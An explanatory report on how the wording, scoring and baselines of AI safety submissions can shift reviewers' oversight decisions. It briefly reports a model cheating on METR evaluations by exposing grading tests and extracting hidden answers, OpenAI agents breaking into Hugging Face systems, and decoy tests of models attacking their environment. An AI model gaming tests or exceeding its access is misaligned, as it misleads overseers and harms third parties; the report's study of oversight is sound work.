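# How the framing of AI risk options in safety reviews and regulatory submissions affects oversight decisions

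## Who writes the risk documents, who reads them and what they decide

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test their models before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and write up the results. Boards, outside evaluators and regulators then judge the models largely from those documents, usually without rerunning the tests. A writer can present the same results in several ways without stating anything false. If reviewers' decisions change with the presentation, then the writer's choices are partly determining decisions that should rest on the facts.

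In this report, a submission is any document that a developer gives to a reviewer, whether published, internal or filed with a regulator. A reviewer is anyone who judges a submission, from a committee inside the company to a government agency.

### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it will test all its models for, what level of capability calls for extra protection, and who decides. The developer writes it, and its staff, governments and the public read it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to such harm. A framework defines the thresholds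 but makes no decision about any single model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) groups the usual contents into intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, while Microsoft and Google publish similar information under other names, and there is no standard structure. The public sees the card only after the developer has decided to release the model, but it can still affect whether a business adopts the model or a regulator starts asking questions.

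A safety case, which comes earlier, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to proceed. The reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In a safety case, a developer has to defend its own thresholds, whereas under a framework it can simply report that it stayed below them. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, though critics dispute how much assurance they give. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier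 run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has built its process around risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering several models. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and estimate how risky the systems are, but they don't have to conclude that the systems are safe. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.

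The last type is the regulatory filing, which a developer writes to meet a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The news outlet CNA reported in September 2026 that the Californian law requires large developers to disclose how they assess certain risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a filing can lead a regulator to investigate or fine the developer, but it is not an application for permission to release a model.

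### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model is a convenient example because OpenAI had published its rules beforehand and posted updates along the way.

Testers first choose what to measure, then which results to pass on to later readers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training, so it built a new set of 20 severe flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did much better on that set than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through both.

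Staff compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. Under the 2025 framework, the report contains the automated test results and "any noteworthy observations" that bear on how to interpret them, so the staff who compile it decide which observations are noteworthy.

The advisory group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper tests. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. In the meantime, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

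A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, the protections against each, how well those protections work, how much risk is left, and "any notable limitations" of the information. Someone also has to choose which limitations to include. The advisory group reads both reports, considers what rival models already make possible, and sends a recommendation with its reasons to the CEO or a person the CEO has named, who makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can see the process and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. Directors who don't demand reports have only the information that management gives them.

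The public is the last audience to receive the risk information. OpenAI said in its post of 1 September that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and gave selected figures in support. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* opened with a numbered list of the most important things to know about the launch, and the first item presented the Critical finding together with the stronger protections. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that access opened first to a limited set of organizations, then to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers. Under the framework, OpenAI may redact or summarize what it publishes, and employees may ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation.

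OpenAI has since added checkpoints that bring reviewers in earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and external release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, without specifying how often the group sees them.

### Who can stop a release, and who sees the raw results

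The power to block a model and access to the underlying evidence turn out to sit with different people.

| Reader | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, plus any further tests it requests | Recommend |
| OpenAI's CEO or a designee | The group's recommendation and reasons | Decide |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | The process, plus any reports they demand | Reverse the decision |
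| Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full risk report, with feedback from staff | Decide |
| Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The approved report, the decision and the feedback | Approve in special cases; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | A risk report with almost no redactions | Publish comments |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Publish findings, within limits |
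| The public | System cards and redacted reports | Comment |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees Anthropic alongside the board. Both must explicitly approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning a comparison with the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also highlights this rule. The drafters' choice of argument therefore helps determine who must approve the report.

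Anthropic's outside reviewers see nearly the whole report and may publish their disagreements with it and their view of the redactions. But the policy gives them no veto, and the report is Anthropic's own account of its evidence. An outside review is required only when the report both covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that public readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the trust can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

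OpenAI went further in sharing raw material in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the outside organizations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as partly trained versions of models, source code and evaluation data. These resources are much closer to the evidence than any summary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted the terms that Apollo published. Under these terms, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

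Critics think the access is too narrow. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Even by OpenAI's account, the assessors' main power is to publish. The people who can stop a release mostly read reports and recommendations. They could ask for the underlying data, and some may already know it well, but neither company's process requires them to look at it.

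### Frames and framing effects

A frame is the way a document presents facts or choices to someone who must judge them. Even the most careful document has one. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It could frame the results as progress since the last model or as a gap still to close.

A framing effect is a change in a decision caused by a change in how the same information is presented. Suppose two equally competent committees receive the same figures. One reads about the progress and approves the release, while the other reads about the gap and asks for another month of tests. If the committees differ in no other way, the difference in their decisions is a framing effect.

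In equivalency framing, two descriptions state the same facts. OpenAI reported that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests. It could have reported the same result by writing that Astra fails to refuse 8.5%.

In emphasis framing, a writer gives some true facts prominence and others little or none. For example, OpenAI's post reports that Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also planted decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the test environment instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A summary that opens with the decoy result will probably leave a different impression from one that opens with the flaws.

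A reference point is the state against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the jailbreak requests, and Astra refused 91.5%. Astra's rate is a gain of 32.5 percentage points if the reference point is Sol's rate, but a loss of 8.5 points if the reference point is a model that refuses every request.

These framings use accurate facts, so checking the facts doesn't expose them as it would a lie or an error. A lie is a statement the writer believes to be false. If OpenAI's logs had shown 80% where its post gave 91.5%, somebody could have caught the lie by reading the logs. CNA noted that in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for misrepresenting the safety of its systems. An error is a false statement the writer believes to be true. OpenAI guarded against one when it distrusted the perfect ExploitBench score and built a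 second test.

Ordinary persuasion is harder to separate from framing. A new result or a better argument gives the reviewer a good reason to change their mind, and equivalency framing does not. Emphasis framing is harder to classify, since putting a serious risk first may be a fair judgement about what matters, but leaving a result out can mislead as badly as a lie. One rough test is to show the reviewer both versions side by side. If they say the difference should not have mattered, the original decision looks like a framing effect, whereas if they say one version told them something they needed, they were responding to information. The test is imperfect because wording can itself be a clue. Worried engineers may be quicker to write "fails", for example, and a reviewer can reasonably take that into account.

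### The argument in four premises

The worry about framing in AI oversight rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The party with an interest in the outcome writes the submission.
2. Several truthful presentations are open to that party.
3. Reviewers decide differently under different presentations.
4. Nothing later in the process corrects the difference.

If all four premises hold, oversight decisions depend partly on how the developer chose to present the facts. If premise 3 is false, framing has no effect. If premise 1 is false, framing would still have an effect, but there would be no particular reason for it to favour release. If premise 4 is false, framing takes up reviewers' time but does not change the final decision.

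Premise 1 fits the published rules, under which OpenAI and Anthropic report on their own models. Both have an interest in release because it brings in revenue. ITPro reported that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which is so far an allegation. Outside authors, or a risk team with real independence inside the company, would count against the premise. Apollo's planned reports are a start on outside authorship. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its own team in July, along with the company's reply that the team remains. A developer may also have an interest in candour, because it loses trust if an overstatement comes out later. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds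 little to the risk from competitors' models.

A template that fixed the figures, comparisons and order before the results came in would count against premise 2, because it would leave the writer no room. System cards have no standard structure, and OpenAI's Safeguards Report has required contents but no required way of expressing them. Some results may leave little room even without such a template. A model that breaks out of a hardened browser unaided is hard to describe reassuringly, and OpenAI did place Astra at its highest level.

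Premise 3 is a claim about how people behave, and it is the premise most open to challenge. Experiments would count against it if professional reviewers, given realistic documents and enough time, made the same decisions whichever version they read. Different decisions would not establish the premise if the reviewers could defend the difference as a response to new information.

Premise 4 would fail if some later reader had the raw results, the time to study them and the power to stop a release. Few readers in the table come close to having all three. Other checks might serve the same purpose. Anthropic shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, any of whom can object, and a critical outside review could embarrass a company into changing course. OpenAI's pauses, and its later decision to hold back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, show that the process can end in a decision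 to stop. They are limited evidence against premise 4, because a company that stops over plainly bad results is responding to facts that few presentations could hide. Stronger evidence would be a close decision that changed because a reviewer went back to the data and disagreed with the summary.

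## Wording and number formats that leave the facts unchanged

For more than forty years, psychologists have used equivalency framing to test whether people decide differently when only the wording changes. Most participants have been students or members of the public, so the results show how people in general respond but do not establish how much wording affects trained reviewers.

### The disease problem

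Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read these options:

- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
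- Programme B: there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will.

A second group of 155 students read the same story with different options:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die. B and D are the same gamble. But 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, and only 22% of the second group did.

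Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently given the other version.

### Working the problem through prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, which holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and that each additional life or dollar matters less the farther it is from that point. By this theory, readers who see "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while readers who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses.

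A later paper put numbers on the theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how much value people attach to an outcome x:

- for gains, v(x) = x^0.88
- for losses, v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra unit count for a little less than the one before. The multiplier of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. Applied to the disease problem, with each outcome multiplied by its probability, the formula gives these scores:

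| Programme | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 200 saved for certain | 200^0.88 | 105.9 |
| B: one-in-three chance of saving 600 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 | 92.8 |
| C: 400 die for certain | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 |
| D: two-in-three chance that 600 die | ⅔ × −2.25 × 600^0.88 | −417.7 |

The preference flips from the certain option to the gamble when the outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. Saving 600 people is valued only about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 (B) is worth less than saving 200 for certain (A). Losing 600 is only about 1.4 times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 (D) is less bad than losing 400 for certain (C).

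The flip comes from the curve of the value function. With an exponent of 1, A would tie with B and C with D. People also hate losses more than they like gains, but the 2.25 that represents this multiplies both C and D, so it doesn't change which one scores higher.

The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people treat some chances as larger or smaller than they are. Under the 1992 estimates, a one-third chance of a gain counts as about 0.34 and a two-thirds chance of a loss as about 0.56. B's score barely changes, but D's improves to about −353, which strengthens the preference for the gamble when outcomes are described as deaths.

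These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The estimates come from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money, so they are unlikely to hold exactly for lives. Taken literally, the theory predicts that everyone will choose A and D, but about a quarter of the students in each group did not. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that the theory does not predict how much of this variation to expect.

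### How large the effect is in general populations

In 1998 Kühberger pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average framing effect of d = 0.31. Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Papers with null results are less likely to be published, so a pooled average can be too high. Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018 with a correction for this, and were surprised that the estimate rose to 0.52.

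Replications suggest a slightly larger effect. The effect was 0.60 in the Many Labs project, which counted every participating laboratory's results, whether or not they were significant. It was 0.61 on a similar measure in a survey across 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The effect in later studies is about half as large as in the original experiment. Kühberger reports that across more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with the original 50. A 2022 project varied the topic, stakes, probabilities and layout, and still found a gap of about 26 points. Some of its gambles were better or worse on average than the certain option, so the effect isn't limited to evenly matched options, where a slight influence could decide the choice.

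A 22-point gap doesn't mean that most people reverse their preference. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, found the full reversal with the disease problem, but in economic policy scenarios, negative wording mostly only weakened the preference for the certain option. The effect also varies a lot with experimental design, from d = 0.16 to 0.91 in the 2018 analysis.

*Framing Effects in Choices With Somewhat Risky Options* notes that little of the research on framing involves options with intermediate levels of risk. This limit matters for oversight because a board deciding whether to release a model now or test it for another month has no certain option.

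### Do the two descriptions mean the same thing?

Researchers usually interpret these results as violations of invariance, the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on how somebody describes the options. That interpretation assumes that both descriptions mean the same thing to readers.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two wordings may not state the same facts, because people can hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Programme A would then save 200 or more, while B would save 200 on average, so A is the better choice. Likewise, if "400 people will die" means 400 or more, D is better than C. On this reading, a student who picks A in one version and D in the other chooses well both times.

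The options with certain outcomes are also described incompletely. The description of Programme A gives the 200 who live but omits the 400 who die, while the description of B states both possible outcomes. In several experiments that Kühberger describes, the framing effect disappeared when the researchers completed the description, as in "200 people saved and 400 people not saved". If incomplete wording were the only cause of the effect, reviewers could protect themselves by insisting on both halves of every figure.

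DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this more thoroughly, with 906 online participants and 521 students. They wrote nine sets of descriptions for each frame, giving the good outcomes, the bad outcomes or both, and compared all 81 pairings. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but some of it remained among people who read complete descriptions of both options. That result rested on only 97 participants. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, 477 of whom read complete descriptions, and found the effect again.

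This also counts against Mandel's reading as a full explanation. If a description gives 200 saved and 400 not saved out of 600, neither number can be a minimum, because the two already add up to 600. Reading "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved" may well explain some of the original 50-point gap, but it's hard to see how it could explain the gap that remains when the descriptions are complete.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise a different objection, which complete descriptions don't resolve. They argue that a speaker's choice of wording conveys information. People tend to describe a thing by whichever property is higher than they expected, so someone who calls a glass half full was probably expecting it to be emptier. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence.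 "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent because each follows from the other, but they are information equivalent only if a reader learns nothing relevant from the choice between them. A doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the treatment does better than most, and a patient who takes the hint isn't being irrational.

That seems right about doctors with no stake in the treatment, but it applies poorly to a developer that wants to release its model. Wording is informative only if the writer would have described a worse result differently. If a developer reports the positive figure whatever the tests show, a reviewer who takes it as a good sign is mistaken. Even a reviewer who responds sensibly to a cue can reach a decision that the developer's choice of words determined, so the concern about oversight doesn't depend on proving reviewers irrational.

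McKenzie and colleagues' second argument is that people often have no settled preference between two options, in which case neither choice is an error, even if the wording determines which one they make. A board that hasn't decided how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth could easily be in this position. The wording would then decide a question that the board's own values had left open, which seems like a reason to be more concerned about who writes the submission.

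The evidence on what people think when they see both versions is mixed. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Frisch in which the framing effect held even for participants who agreed on reflection that they should treat the two versions alike. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently, and that arguments for and against treating the versions alike have little effect on them. A reviewer who sees both wordings side by side may therefore defend answering differently despite having learned nothing from the change in wording, so this comparison is a weaker test for a framing effect than it first appears.

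### Block rates, leak rates and counts

A developer can report the same safeguard performance in several ways. If its safeguards block 99.5% of harmful requests, it could instead report that 0.5% get through, or one in every 200. If users make 2 million harmful requests a year, it could report that 10,000 get through annually, or about 27 a day.

The disease problem is an imperfect guide here because the reader is judging a single figure, not deciding whether to take a gamble. Psychologists call this attribute framing, and the evidence on it is thinner. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, pooled 51 studies and estimated the effect at d = 0.26, compared with 0.44 for risky choices. A later meta-analysis of food labels, which Kühberger summarizes, found that positive wording strongly improved people's attitudes (0.82) but hardly changed what they intended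 to do (0.05). Likewise, reading "99.5% blocked" might improve a reviewer's opinion of a model without changing their decision. Kühberger also cites work in which the effect shrank or vanished once people had tried the product. Reviewers who can test a model directly may therefore be less affected by wording than those who only read about it, though none of these studies involved AI.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading either survival rates or death rates. In both versions, 10 of every 100 surgery patients died immediately and no radiation patients did, but more of the surgery patients were alive after five years. Of the people who read survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read death rates. Radiation's advantage apparently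 seems larger when it is described as cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to 0% than when it is described as raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%.

The same thing could happen with safeguards. Suppose a developer improves its block rate from 99% to 99.5%, so that its leak rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The 1992 formula values the improvement at about 0.25 if the block rates are entered as gains, and at about 1.03, four times as much, if the leak rates are entered as losses. The formula was never meant for percentages of this kind, but the direction is plausible, because half a point looks trivial next to 99, while "half as many attacks get through" sounds like a large improvement. A developer will therefore do better to cite the block rate when it wants to show that its safeguards are good enough, and the leak rate when it wants to show how much they have improved, and it can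 do both in the same document.

A reviewer needs the number of attempts to turn a rate into a count. If a submission reports that safeguards block 99.5% of attempts, the reviewer can work out that 0.5% get through, but not that this amounts to 10,000 answers unless the submission also states that number. The count doesn't measure harm, since most of the 10,000 answers might be useless to an attacker, but it does show how many attempts get past the safeguards, which neither percentage can.

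### Relative and absolute change

Jailbreak refusals rose by 32.5 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which can also be expressed as a 55% increase in refusals or a 79% cut in the requests the model failed to refuse.

Relative and absolute changes in risk give more sharply different impressions when the harm is rare. If the yearly chance of a serious incident goes from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, a writer can report that the risk has tripled or that it has risen by 0.002 percentage points. Readers can't tell from the first wording how small the risk was, or from the second how fast it is growing. The two wordings are equivalent only in a document that also gives the risk before and after the change. A submission that reports only the tripling or only the 0.002-point rise omits information, so it uses emphasis framing rather than equivalency framing.

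Writers can also describe a reduction in risk as the complete elimination of one part of it. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people judged a vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when it was described as "effective in half the cases" than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains of virus. A developer could truthfully say that a filter halves the number of successful attacks or, if the attacks it stops are all those of one common type, that it stops every attack of that type. Judging by the vaccine experiment, the second description would probably impress reviewers more, although the same number of attacks would get through.

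Describing a safeguard in stages can also make it seem more certain than it is. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's games, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where they could take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the $30, though they would get it only if they reached the second round. When other players saw the same odds in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 42% chose the $30. Similarly, "we ban every account that our monitoring flags" sounds like complete protection even if monitoring flags only a quarter of abusive accounts.

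### "Low" and "very low"

Some submissions describe risk with a word instead of a number. METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, called the company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" with respect to the dangers of automated AI research and of models copying themselves beyond human control. In the same sentence, METR put the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This number is useful, but it measures capability, and a rating of "low" risk can't be calculated from it.

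One reader may take "low risk" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another may take it to mean one in a million. If a developer's framework ties each word to a range of probabilities, a reviewer can translate "very low" back into numbers and lose only some precision. Without such ranges, the reviewer can accept the writer's judgement or ask for the reasoning behind it, but can't check it.

Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival to prospect theory, gives some reason to think that readers will remember the word used in a rating. It holds that people reduce numbers to a simple gist wherever they can, so that "200 saved" becomes "some people saved". A rating gives them the gist directly. Small words can also change the gist. Kühberger reports an example from Moxey and Sanford in which "a few passengers were killed" leads naturally to "which is a terrible thing", and "few passengers were killed" to "which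 is a good thing". Similarly, "few attacks succeeded" and "a few attacks succeeded" could describe the same test log.

### When the same runs give different figures

A block rate and a leak rate come from the same count. Sometimes a tester has to decide how to count, and different decisions produce different results from the same runs. This scoring choice is easy to confuse with rewording because the data don't change in either case.

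METR (2026) ran into an extreme example in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

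| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The Decoder noted that, depending on which figure is used, the model ranks either somewhat below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose figure is 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. After discarding the cheating, it had no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The Decoder also reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer.

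A practical test for telling rewording from scoring is whether a reader could work out the second figure from the first. Any reader can subtract 99.5 from 100, but none could get from 11.3 hours to 270 without knowing which runs METR had marked as cheating. A reviewer therefore needs the author's help to undo a scoring choice, which METR gave by publishing all three figures. A report with only the first figure would have contained nothing false and followed METR's usual method.

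Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the rules, which matters to a customer who wants honest work. Someone worried about losing control of the model may care more about what it can achieve by any means, and counting cheating as success comes closer to measuring that. The standard rule counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower headline score and looks less capable than it is, even though the cheating should worry a reviewer.

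METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The decision would be harder for a reviewer bound by a fixed limit on the time horizon. Under a 24-hour limit, the model would pass if cheating counted as failure, but fail under either of the other scoring rules.

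## The baseline against which a model's risk is measured

A developer can report how dangerous a model is, or how much more dangerous it is than a comparison case, called the baseline. The developer usually picks the baseline, and the choice can make the same test results look like a large increase in risk or almost none.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, with no comparison case subtracted. For harms that people commit with a model's help, a simplified formula is:

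absolute risk = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Marginal risk is the difference that the model makes:

marginal risk = absolute risk with the model − absolute risk at the baseline

Many tests for dangerous capabilities address only the middle term of the first formula. They measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. Uplift is a good guide to marginal risk only if the model doesn't change the other two terms, but it might. If a model makes an attack look feasible, more people may try it, and an uplift test wouldn't measure that increase.

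In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, GovAI researchers Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for estimating absolute risk, while a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities. The researchers think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

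Developers and evaluators can choose from several baselines:

- **No AI, or only older tools.** When Anthropic defines dangerous help with novel chemical and biological weapons, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.
- **The developer's previous model.** OpenAI used this baseline when it compared Astra's jailbreak results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **A competitor's model.** This may be a model that people can reach only through the competitor's own service.
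- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download these and run them without the developer's supervision.
- **Human performance.** Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators need to measure human performance more rigorously, and report more openly how they did it, before such comparisons can mean much.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used.

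### Three increases from one set of results

Suppose a developer tests how often novices succeed at a harmful task. Without AI they succeed 10 times in 1,000. They succeed 24 times with the developer's old model, 28 times with the best competing model and 30 times with the new one. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 at the baseline | Extra successes with the new model | How the developer could report it |
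|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 20 | A threefold rise |
| The old model | 24 | 6 | A 25% rise |
| The best competing model | 28 | 2 | A 7% rise |

All three descriptions are accurate, but they use different baselines. The first shows how much the new model helps compared with having no AI. The second shows what has changed since the developer's last release. The third shows how much the new model adds for novices who can already use the competitor's model.

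A baseline works much like the reference point in prospect theory, but readers can't convert one baseline comparison into another with arithmetic, as they can convert a block rate into a leak rate. Someone who reads only "7% above the best competing model" can't work out that novices are three times as successful as they would be without AI. A submission that gives only one of the three comparisons therefore uses emphasis framing. None of the comparisons shows whether 30 successes in 1,000 is acceptable, because that depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does.

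A human baseline could make the model look safer still. If trained specialists succeed 400 times in 1,000, the developer could truthfully report that novices with its model are over 90% less successful than specialists. The choice of test participants also matters. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes company thresholds because they often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A test on novices could miss the risk from a model that mostly helps people who already have some skill.

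The competitor's figure needs particular care because it may come from tests of the competitor's model without safeguards. Suppose novices succeed 28 times in 1,000 when the competitor switches the safeguards off for testing, but only 12 times in 1,000 with the public version. If the developer releases its own model without safeguards, the real increase is 18 successes per 1,000, nine times the figure in the table.

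Small differences are also hard to measure. If the figures came from trials with 1,000 novices in each group, the 95% interval for the gap between the new model and no AI would be about 8 to 32 extra successes per 1,000, which is enough to conclude that the new model is more dangerous than no AI. The interval for the gap between the new model and its best competitor would run from about 13 fewer successes to 17 more, so the trial couldn't establish which model is more dangerous. A finding of "no statistically significant increase over the best available model" would therefore be weak reassurance, since a trial of this size would usually fail to detect an increase this small.

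### How small increases add up

Suppose a company adopts the rule that a new model may be no more than 10% riskier than the best model already available. The new model in the example would pass, and each model that passes can become the baseline for the next one. If every release uses the full allowance, risk after eight releases is 1.1^8 = 2.14 times what it was at the start. Successes would rise from 28 per 1,000 to 60, six times the rate without AI, even though every release obeyed the rule. If four companies took turns and each released two models a year, this would take one year.

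A developer could also get around the rule by taking smaller steps. The rule would block a model that is 21% riskier than the best one available, but the developer could first release a weaker version that is 10% riskier, wait for that version to become the baseline, and then release the full model, which is only 10% riskier than the new baseline.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this problem "risk creep". The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the companies that use marginal risk have acknowledged the problem. Alaga and Chen raise the same concern about post-AI baselines, that each model can look safe because it adds little risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers specify which type of baseline they use, disclose more about what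 drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

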